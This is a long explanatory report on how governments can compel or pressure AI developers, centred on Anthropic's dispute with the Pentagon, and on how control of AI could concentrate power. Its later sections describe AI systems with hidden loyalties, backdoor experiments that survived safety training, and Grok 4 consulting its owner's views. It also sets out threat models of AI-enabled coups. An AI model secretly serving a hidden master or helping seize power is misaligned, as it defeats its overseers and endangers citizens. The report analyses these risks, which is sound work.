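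The Review says Beijing might change its mind if a developer became indispensable and then resisted guidance, or if a model caused a serious safety or political incident. Other possible causes are war or a crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough while China still relied on firms with other priorities, and a move by Chinese developers to run their models on foreign computers. Even then, the Review expects officials to start with tighter licences, compulsory access and partnerships with state companies.

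It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved with the military, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. The finding about Chinese labs is disputed. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

The Review argues that Beijing knows compulsion has drawbacks. A state-run lab might lose its best researchers, experiment more slowly and fall behind even with privileged access to chips. The travel rules could also drive away talent without a state takeover, since they give ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Future founders may start abroad after seeing what happened to Manus, whose owners got into trouble partly because they had started in China and moved later.

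Beijing could answer that it would lose more people by doing nothing. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that American companies offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that China has done a "very good job" of bringing talent home, although "these might be one way journeys". There is little sign of a slowdown so far, and Moonshot presented Kimi K3 two months after the travel restrictions became public, though it must have done most of the work on that model earlier. The damage, if it comes, will be in students who decide not to return. These harms look real but gradual, and Beijing may not notice them until it is too late to change course.

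### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes the European Commission, the Union's executive, solely responsible for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, among other duties. Those with the most capable models must also test for serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this most capable group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with four main powers.

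| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check whether the developer complies | Records about the model |
| Evaluate the model | If the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access through an interface or other technical means, including source code |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate | Control over sales in the EU |
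| Fine the developer | For a deliberate or negligent breach, including a refusal to give access | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. A withdrawal order could cost more, because the company would lose the European market while the order lasted. The Commission's power to order a withdrawal resembles the power the US government used against Fable 5. But the Act is public, the Commission must give its legal basis and reasons when it asks for access, and a developer can challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

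The law lets the Commission examine a model and keep it off the market, but not own it, use it for its own work, make the developer drop a safeguard for a favoured agency or choose the first customers. Its access to source code is the closest it comes to having custody of a model. The relevant article doesn't mention weights. The Commission might argue that "technical means" include them, but it could ask for them only to evaluate the model and would have to keep them confidential.

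The EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026) concludes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that a European lab refusing a military use would have only its contract to rely on. The AI Act indeed wouldn't protect the lab, but the exclusion also means that nobody can use the Act to force a developer to work for an army. A government that wanted to do so would need a national law, which the developer could contest in a national court. France, where the developer Mistral is based, has such a law. Its defence code, as amended in 2023, lets the cabinet requisition people, goods and services to meet a serious threat to the country. This power is broader than anything in the AI Act and would probably matter more to Mistral in a war.

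### Could Britain compel access?

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. It got the Astra models without their safeguards this way, so the British government has had little reason to find out whether it could demand them. Parliament didn't have AI models in mind when it wrote any of the laws the government might try to use.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with a judge's approval, order a telecommunications operator to take steps that national security requires or to keep the ability to hand over data. Its definition of an operator is broad and might include a company that runs a chatbot. In early 2025 the government reportedly used the act to demand access to encrypted backups on Apple's servers, and Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users. A similar order might cover records of what people ask a model, but it is much less clear that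 one could cover the model's weights.

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, UK ministers can block takeovers and some sales of software or intellectual property, or attach conditions to them. They could use these powers to stop a model from passing to a new owner, as Beijing did with Manus, but only when there is a deal to act on.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes furthest, letting ministers make temporary regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, in an emergency that threatens serious damage. Model weights might count as property, though a court would have to decide, and they would have to be on a server in Britain. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and Parliament can reject them. The government didn't use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London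 but belongs to an American company, and a British order to copy its models could conflict with American export controls.

### States that depend on foreign models

A country with no leading developer can lose access to models because of a dispute it has no part in. The Fable 5 order in June, for example, affected customers everywhere. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that the order gave every technology adviser from Ireland to Israel a reason to recommend a national alternative.

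A new model alone wouldn't make these countries independent. Prospect cites a Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project report which found that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet control 85% of Canada's cloud computing, and close to 70% in most countries. A Canadian ministry that replaced Claude with a Canadian model on Amazon's servers would still depend on a company subject to American law.

A government's cheapest option is to download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. For the trillion-weight model described earlier, 500 copies would need about 2,000 chips, or $100 million at an assumed $50,000 each. Many governments could afford that, and no foreign power could switch the model off because they would hold it themselves. But the model would be a few months behind the best closed ones. That lag would hardly matter to a tax office, but it might matter to an agency defending government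 networks, because models' hacking skills have improved so quickly.

Other governments are building their own models. Prospect mentions Canada and France, and expresses hope that national systems will draw on carefully chosen archives and reflect national values. Such a model could serve schools and courts well, but it wouldn't match a frontier model at hacking or research unless the state paid for a similar amount of compute. American companies design most of the best chips, and the US government controls their export.

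Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and The Cairo Review expects American interventions to make them more attractive to foreign governments that want predictable access. But Beijing may be no more predictable than Washington. The Review thinks Beijing would take steps such as limiting foreign access to Chinese models before it seized a developer. Other countries could keep using the copies they had already downloaded, but they would get no new versions.

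## Can a developer refuse, and does refusing work?

Refusing a government demand raises three separate questions: whether the law lets a developer refuse, whether the company can survive refusing, and whether refusing limits what the state can do. A company can be ruined for a refusal it had every right to make, or survive comfortably without its refusal having changed anything.

US law mostly lets a developer refuse. A company doesn't have to sign an ordinary contract with the Pentagon, and no court has decided whether a Defense Production Act order could make it supply a model on the Pentagon's terms. But the right to refuse doesn't stop the government from taking the company from its owners. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) points out that the government's power to take property, if it pays for it, extends to shares. In the paper's simplest example,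 a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, so the government gets control for $200 million. The president would need a statute to take the shares.

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself. Government agencies provide less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its prospectus (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, the company takes in $200 million, the most the two-year Pentagon agreement was worth, in just over two days.

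Anthropic could not afford to lose its other customers or its data centres. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, the company had about $131 billion in hand and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. It can keep those promises only if businesses keep buying Claude and investors keep expecting them to.

### Ways to refuse, and how they fail

The simplest way for a developer to refuse is to decline the contract, or the clause, as Anthropic did. Refusing fails if a competitor accepts, and it doesn't take back what the customer already has. The Pentagon's installed copies of Claude kept running after February. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said the department was still using Claude in late September, for intelligence work and in operations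 against Iran.

A developer can go to court, but a judge can only stop the government from punishing it, not make the Pentagon want its product. The developer may also have to win more than once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for every contractor that relies on Claude. Anthropic may still win in the D.C. Circuit. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By then the Pentagon will have done without Claude for months, so a victory might help the next company more than Anthropic.

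Limits trained into the model are harder to remove through negotiation than contractual limits, because changing a contract doesn't change the weights. But they are crude, because a model that sorts messages can't determine whether the programme behind them is lawful, and an operator can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Anyone who has the weights can also try to train the limits out. Since September such limits have carried a legal risk too, because the D.C. Circuit majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it.

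Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The ruling does let officials designate a company over a safeguard they dislike, although the Pentagon has accepted at least one safeguard, OpenAI's "safety layer".

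Individual employees can refuse by resigning, which works if they are hard to replace and many leave together. Usually only a few leave, and those who stay are the ones who minded least, so the next demand meets less resistance. A company that refuses can gain staff instead. Prospect mentions speculation that Anthropic's stance has helped it recruit and keep researchers.

A developer could also move abroad, but it would have to leave its American data centres behind, and the Commerce Department could require a licence to export the model weights. The new host country might make its own demands, as France can under its defence code. Beijing's treatment of the founders of Manus showed that a government can still pressure a company through people who remain in the country.

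### What can the government do to a company that refuses?

The threat to Anthropic's customers harmed the company more than the cancelled contract did. Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic had no legal basis, as the government later conceded, but some customers acted on it at once. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten defence start-ups backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it. But Amodei told investors and the public that "the vast majority of our customers are unaffected", CBS News reports. Both accounts can be true, since few of Anthropic's customers do military work.

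The damage to a company's reputation may last longer than the order that caused it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Officials could also pressure the companies that host Claude. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, by some point in 2029. Musk sells a competing model, and in February he took the administration's side, writing that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization", according to PBS. SpaceX has told investors that good relations with federal agencies are critical to its business, Mint reports. If the Pentagon asked such a host to drop Anthropic, the request wouldn't need legal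 force to succeed. No such request is publicly known, and SpaceXAI could lose about $3.1 billion a month by agreeing to one.

The government could also apply pressure less visibly, through chips and electricity. If the Pentagon put a priority rating on a contract with one of Anthropic's competitors, the competitor's orders for chips and computing time would go ahead of Anthropic's. Federal agencies also control some of the land and permits that new data centres and power lines need. Anthropic has little spare computing capacity. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of the company's prospectus, reports that if Anthropic lost a large facility, its other sites might be unable to cover the loss.

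Export controls act fastest, as the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 showed, while investigations take longer. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, but it is also investigating other AI companies, so that inquiry isn't evidence of retaliation. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus to expect "political backlash" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Newsbeast lists investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions among the forms this could take. Visa decisions may be the hardest to challenge, because a company can contest a rule in court but judges rarely review a consulate's refusal to let a researcher into the country.

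None of these measures gives the state a model. They work as threats, and only if the company expects refusing to harm it more than giving in. Anthropic refused, and says its exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business, but on November 19 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing so far, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A start-up that sold mainly to the armed forces would probably have had to give in or close.

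### Apple in 2016 and Google in 2018

In December 2015 a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but couldn't unlock it, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple had already handed over backups from its own servers, but it refused to write the software, arguing that the government would then ask for the same thing for many other phones.

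Apple seemed ideally placed to refuse, since an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed. But on March 21, the day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. The FBI reportedly paid about $900,000 for the method and found little of use on the phone. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that FBI staff hadn't pursued every possible solution before the government told the court it needed Apple's help.

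The refusal delayed the FBI by about six weeks. The government got the contents of the phone but not a ruling that it could make a company write such software, which may have mattered more to it. The lack of such a ruling still helps AI developers, because the government would want to cite one if it ever ordered a company to retrain its model.

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. When Google's part in it became public in 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

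Other contractors continued the work. Palantir became the main one, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google had dropped its pledge about weapons that February, and in July it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed agreements with the same ceiling, and the prototypes' intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the agreements from documents that The Intercept sued to get. By the time of the 2026 dispute, Palantir was running Maven partly on Claude, so Google's refusal had helped create an opening that Anthropic later filled.

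The Pentagon therefore got a much larger version of the software, and eventually Google's cooperation as well. The protest did keep Google out of weapons work for more than six years. It may also have encouraged the Pentagon, which was trying to win back engineers, to adopt ethical principles for AI in 2020. Nobody knows how much the protest delayed Maven.

### What does one refusal cost the state?

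If the state can buy a slightly worse model from someone else, one company's refusal deprives it of roughly the difference between the two models. Suppose the leading company refuses, but the next-best developer is willing to sell and is two months behind. In two months, that developer will match the leader's current model, and the state will be able to do everything it wanted to do. The same delay recurs with each new generation of models.

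The length of task a model can complete gives a rough way to express this in terms of ability. AISI calculates from METR's results that this length doubles about every 4.2 months. If the leader's model can complete tasks that take an expert 10 hours, a model *g* months behind can complete tasks that take 10 × 2<sup>−*g*/4.2</sup> hours.

| Who refuses | The state's best substitute | Months behind | Task length |
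|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None needed | 0 | 10 hours |
| The leader, with close rivals | The second company | 2 (assumed) | 7.2 hours |
| All the leading companies | An open-weight model | 4 to 6 | 5.2 to 3.7 hours |
| A leader that is a year ahead | The second company | 12 | 1.4 hours |

Only the second row resembles the situation in 2026, when the leading developers were within a few months of one another. The two-month figure is a guess, and the true gap depends on the task. In hacking, it has sometimes been smaller. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones only a month after reporting that Mythos Preview had done so. If the company that refuses isn't in the lead, the state may lose no capability.

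The table can also understate the importance of a short delay, because a particular ability can appear suddenly, as one did on AISI's Zero Energy range.

If every leading company refused, the government would fall back on open-weight models. Many of the best are Chinese, and a defence ministry would have to check them for hidden behaviour before it trusted them. A joint refusal would therefore hurt the government, but it would be hard to maintain. The more companies refuse, the more the government will offer the first one to accept, since that company becomes its only good supplier. Competitors that formally agreed to refuse could face an antitrust case. They could lawfully reach the same position separately, but then none could count on the others to keep refusing.

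A company with a year's lead would have no close substitute, which would give it by far the most bargaining power over a government that respected its right to refuse. The lack of a substitute would also give a less patient government the strongest reason to compel the company, or to ask Congress for a law to take it over. A joint refusal would likewise leave the government without a close substitute, but it might persuade Congress that the whole industry had to be compelled.

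### What Anthropic's refusal changed

The Pentagon had substitutes for Anthropic within days. Michael said in a podcast soon after the break that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted the Pentagon's terms, though some still had to prepare their systems for classified work (WTOP). Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI had been cleared for classified use the same week that Anthropic refused.

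Switching took much longer than finding a new supplier. In mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of Palantir's work on Maven "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, more than seven months after Hegseth set a six-month deadline, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

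These figures come from the department, which hasn't explained how it counts a workflow or a workload. The BBC's sources also contradict Michael about Maven, saying Claude was still part of it about a week before the October statement. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these models are "not just plug and play". A refusal can therefore set the state's work back by months even if an equally good model is available. In this case the disruption was modest because the Pentagon could keep using Claude during the move.

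Michael claimed the replacements were better, saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the campaign against Anthropic, so he was unlikely to report disappointment. The former officials who went to court pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign that the Pentagon was losing something. An anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, largely because the Pentagon's platform didn't let users build agents or connect AI to their email. That is a factor of 12, compared with about 1.4 for the two-month lag in the table. This is one person's impression, but the limits of the Pentagon's own software may have hurt it more than losing Anthropic as a supplier.

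The refusal also led the Pentagon to want several suppliers at once. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake that it should have corrected anyway. With several models already installed, the department could much more quickly replace the next company that refuses, so that refusal would have less effect.

It's harder to tell whether the Pentagon can now do the things Anthropic wanted to prevent. On weapons, the two sides may have been closer than they sounded. Michael told the podcast that he had asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond and about a drone swarm, and that Anthropic had offered an exception each time. He rejected exceptions because he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

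Anthropic was refusing something specific on surveillance. Michael said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance. But a source told Axios that his last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data bought from brokers about Americans, such as their locations, web browsing and finances (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026)). Both accounts can be true if the Pentagon doesn't regard analyzing purchased data as mass surveillance. In that case "any lawful use" allows it, and Anthropic's refusal could prevent it only if every other supplier refused too.

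OpenAI says it did keep limits. On the day of the deadline, Sam Altman said he shared Anthropic's "red lines". That night he announced OpenAI's agreement and said it contained principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. A few days later, after public criticism, he said the two sides had added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. If that wording is enforceable, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic, and Anthropic's public stand probably helped. But the word "deliberate" could still let an agency search data it had obtained incidentally, and a promise that only restates the law changes when the law does. To judge how effective the limits are, outsiders would need the full contract and some way to check how the department uses the model.

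Because Anthropic sued, the public also learned the terms of Claude Gov, the contents of Michael's memo, and that the company couldn't alter an installed model. Before that, citizens had little idea what limits applied to military AI or who had written them. Congress has not passed a law on surveillance or autonomous weapons in response, so the Pentagon's legal powers over Americans' data are unchanged.

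Customers may have rewarded Anthropic as well. Prospect says that standing up to the government likely won it some customers, and notes that it took market share from OpenAI in 2026. But in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited its lead mostly to an early focus on business customers, which began long before the dispute. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes mainly to its models comparing less well with competitors' models. Most buyers seem to care more about which model works best than about how its developer treats the Pentagon, though the refusal evidently didn't drive many of them away.

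The court rulings also help developers that refuse later, because an official who wants to punish a company for its public statements now has to expect a lawsuit. As long as both rulings stand, a developer that refuses can expect to lose its Pentagon work but keep most of its other customers. Anthropic could accept that outcome because the Pentagon was a small part of its business.

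## How could control by one party concentrate power?

A government needs help from many people besides AI developers. It needs soldiers to follow orders, police officers to make arrests, officials to process paperwork, and workers to keep the power on. Any of them can refuse. The main fear about one party controlling very capable AI is that AI could do their work, so a leader would no longer need their consent.

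### What refusal has prevented

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut the city down. He gave up within five days. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Refusal doesn't always work. When the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the leadership had him arrested and sent the army in under other officers.

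People refuse out of self-interest as well as conscience. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations and make their victory look certain. A leader with an automated force could skip that step because he wouldn't have to convince his troops that he would win.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the need for human helpers limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army by themselves. A hypothetical example shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose an illegal plan needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99<sup>500</sup>,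 about 0.7%. With only five people, it is 95%. Real plotters pick helpers they trust, and people influence one another, so a large plot has better odds than this, but it is still much harder to keep secret than a small one.

Rulers also depend on their people for money. Amodei thinks democracy rests ultimately on the economy's need for the whole population, and that it may lose that support if AI does most of the work. Oil states provide a rough test, since their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing workers. Many of them are autocracies, and some political scientists think oil is part of the reason, though others disagree. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that losing economic leverage endangers people most where their institutions are already weak.

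A military AI system could also, in principle, refuse an unlawful order, as a good officer would. Current models refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. Whether a military system refused would depend on who trained it and who could retrain it. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause doesn't make a model refuse unlawful orders, and the department's own lawyers decide which uses are lawful.

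### The Forethought report

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*, which the research institute Forethought published in April 2025. Davidson also discussed it at length in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The report argues that a very small group, or even one person, could seize a state, including an established democracy, by using future AI that is more broadly capable than people. It identifies three new dangers.

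The first way is through a workforce of AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders. If AI systems replaced many of them, somebody would have to decide whom the systems obeyed, and a president could insist that they obey him. He might not have to hide this, since a chain of command that ends with the president sounds normal. The danger would appear only when his orders conflicted with the law. No country has an army like this today, so this is a scenario, although the history of people refusing orders is well documented.

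The second is hidden loyalty. A system could work normally for its official owner but serve somebody else's interests when it mattered. The report's main concern is the leaders of AI projects, who could build such systems and supply them to the armed forces. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty might also pass from one generation to the next without further human help.

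There is some evidence that a model could be given a secret loyalty to its maker. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models with hidden harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. These were experiments, and nobody has publicly reported finding a frontier model with a secret loyalty. In a milder case in July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match its owner's views, and the company changed the model's instructions. It is somewhat reassuring that outsiders spotted the problem within days, but they could see Grok's searches, and a hidden loyalty might not produce such visible evidence.

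The third danger is exclusive access to abilities that could help a group take power, such as hacking, weapons design, strategic planning and persuasion. The amount of AI labour matters as well as its skill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and 10 million on intelligence. A group with sole access to this could plan and do research on a scale that now takes a superpower's government, without hiring anybody who might object. So far, hacking is the only one of these abilities for which there is much public evidence.

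The dangers reinforce one another. People with exclusive access to the best model would be best able to hide a loyalty in other systems, and nobody else would have an equally good model to look for it with.

### A head of government with unrestricted models

An American president who wanted to stay in office regardless of the vote could begin by getting frontier models without usage restrictions. Developers could refuse, but one company's refusal would do little if another agreed. Congress could deny him the money or write its own limits. A court probably couldn't do much, since an agency can legally buy software on generous terms. The government has largely taken this step already, for ordinary reasons, and it doesn't show what any president intends.

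Next he uses the models for surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or roughly one for every 180 people, and even more informants. They could still listen to only a small part of what people said. If 340 million Americans each speak 16,000 words a day, an analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read everything said by between seven and eight people, so the government would need about 45 million analysts. A language model doing the same work would have to process about 7 trillion word fragments a day. At an assumed price of ten cents per million fragments, this would cost around $265 million a year, excluding microphones and transcription, which the US government could easily afford.

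No agency is known to record everybody, and it is unclear whether one legally could. Amodei says it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public, because the Fourth Amendment mainly protects what people can reasonably expect to keep private. That may be too pessimistic, because a court could treat recordings of everyone's street conversations the way the Supreme Court treated phone location history in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from the phone company, partly because a long record reveals far more than a single sighting.

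The president could more easily use data that people have already given to companies. Agencies can buy Americans' locations and browsing records from brokers without a warrant, and have done so. Amodei points out that this gap in the law is older than AI, but that AI makes the data much more revealing. A broker's file might show that someone's phone was in a particular church on Sundays and at a protest in June. A person would need time to interpret each file, but a model could interpret millions and rank the people in them by how likely they are to oppose the president. In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop most such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

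Congress could still close the gap, and the brokers could refuse to sell. Judges could intervene too, but only if somebody brings them a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't show that the government was going to intercept their calls. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. An appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it the same year. The courts and Congress checked the NSA only after an insider had talked, and a programme that AI ran with a small staff would have far fewer insiders who could reveal it.

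The closest real example is in Xinjiang, in western China, where police used a system that combined data on residents and flagged people as suspicious. According to Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706. This is strong evidence that automated flagging can lead to mass detention, but weaker evidence that a state can do without people, because China also used large numbers of police, officials and guards.

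In the third step, the president acts on the list. A model could search millions of tax returns, permits and visa files for mistakes by his opponents, and most people have made some. In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax service, a list of supporters of President Nixon's opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in a safe and, with his superior's agreement, did nothing. If the White House had controlled software that chose whom to audit, it might not have had to ask Walters. Many other people could still block the president. Prosecutors would have to bring the cases, judges and juries would have to convict, and most American police work for states, counties and cities, not the president. Needing all these people to cooperate is perhaps the strongest check on him before he has an automated force.

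The fourth step is to get that force. Amodei argues that trained soldiers are more likely than automated drones to object to an unlawful order. But Congress would have to pay for the drones, factories would have to build a great many of them, and crews or machines would have to maintain them. Generals would notice that the drones obeyed the president's office directly and could warn Congress. All of this is hypothetical. Drones are already important in Ukraine, as Amodei notes, but they are not yet fully autonomous.

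Finally, the president loses the election and orders the drones to protect him. Only the remaining human soldiers, the state governments, and striking workers could still stop him. A strike would be a much less serious threat if AI ran the power stations and ports instead of people. Many people could have stopped him earlier, but they had little reason to, because each purchase was legal and probably useful. By the time the reason is obvious, too few people may still be able to stop him.

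### A company that keeps its best model

A company's path to concentrated power starts when its leaders decide not to sell their best model. They can say, perhaps sincerely, that it is too dangerous to release, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview. Employees or the board could object, but investors might object sooner, because a model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly and developers have enormous compute bills. The company would probably sell its second-best model and use the best one to improve its research and products.

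Economic power could become concentrated next. Ben Thompson of Stratechery argues that leading developers have a strong reason to replace the software companies that now use their models, because whoever deals with the customer directly is hard to replace. They also want to learn from how people work. He quotes an estimate that a $200 monthly subscription buys $8,000 worth of use from Anthropic or $14,000 from OpenAI. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, including data from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch misuse and wouldn't train on it, but Thompson suspects it eventually will.

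That suspicion is only a guess, and he has even weaker grounds for his larger conclusion that Anthropic's leaders think nobody else should build frontier models and want power over everyone. He infers this from Anthropic's plan to make Fable secretly less useful to rival developers. But companies commonly try to hold back competitors without wanting power over everyone, and OpenAI also forbids customers to use its models to build competing ones. He is right, though, that sincere people can be dangerous. He writes, "I respect this alignment, and I fear it," referring to the match between Anthropic's mission and its business.

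Customers can stop this step by going elsewhere, and antitrust authorities can block purchases or break a company up. Competitors can copy at least the model abilities that the company has sold. Thompson himself describes a future in which cheap copies make models interchangeable and developers never recover their costs. He also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who thinks politics would not tolerate all the profits going to a few models. Thompson replies that politics tolerated the loss of whole industries to globalization. So far the big developers have grown quickly but have not taken over the economy, and Anthropic still depends on larger companies' cloud services.

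In the third step, money turns into political influence. Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth was about 2% of US output, equivalent to about $600 billion now. In January he put Musk's fortune at about $700 billion. He guesses that AI and related companies could come to be worth $30 trillion, and someone who owned a tenth of one $10 trillion company would have $1 trillion. Amodei says AI companies could also influence their customers directly, by using their products to "brainwash" them. No public evidence supports so strong a word, but a small slant in the answers that hundreds of millions of people read about an election might be enough to affect the result.

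Political spending has already begun. In August 2025 a group of political committees backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic, which Amodei says tries to be "a policy actor and not a political one", gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Voters, legislators and journalists can resist this influence. The two sides are also spending against each other, which wouldn't happen if one company had all the money.

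The last step is coercion, and a company has no obvious place to start. The nearest precedent is the East India Company, which Amodei mentions as a business that took on some functions of a state. By the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 but didn't end its rule until 1858. By then many of the company's Indian soldiers had rebelled, a danger that a company with an automated army would not face.

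It would first have to build the army, though, and police, tax officials and neighbours would notice a private drone factory. It could avoid this problem by planting a hidden loyalty in systems the state already uses. The government's lawyers raised a similar fear in the Anthropic case. Military testers could catch a hidden loyalty, and employees could report one. If both failed, the armed forces could still disconnect the system, provided they had kept a way to work without it.

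Noah Smith concludes in Noahpinion that if Anthropic alone had superintelligence and kept it under control, Amodei would in effect be "the Emperor of Earth". Smith skips most of the steps above. Even a company with a superhuman model would need time to turn it into factories, political allies or control of other people's machines, and others could act during that time.

### Which holder is more dangerous?

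Amodei ranks the possible abusers of AI by how much they worry him. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance system. Democracies with strong AI are second, undemocratic countries with large data centres but no leading developer are third, and AI companies are fourth. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to call such companies a risk.

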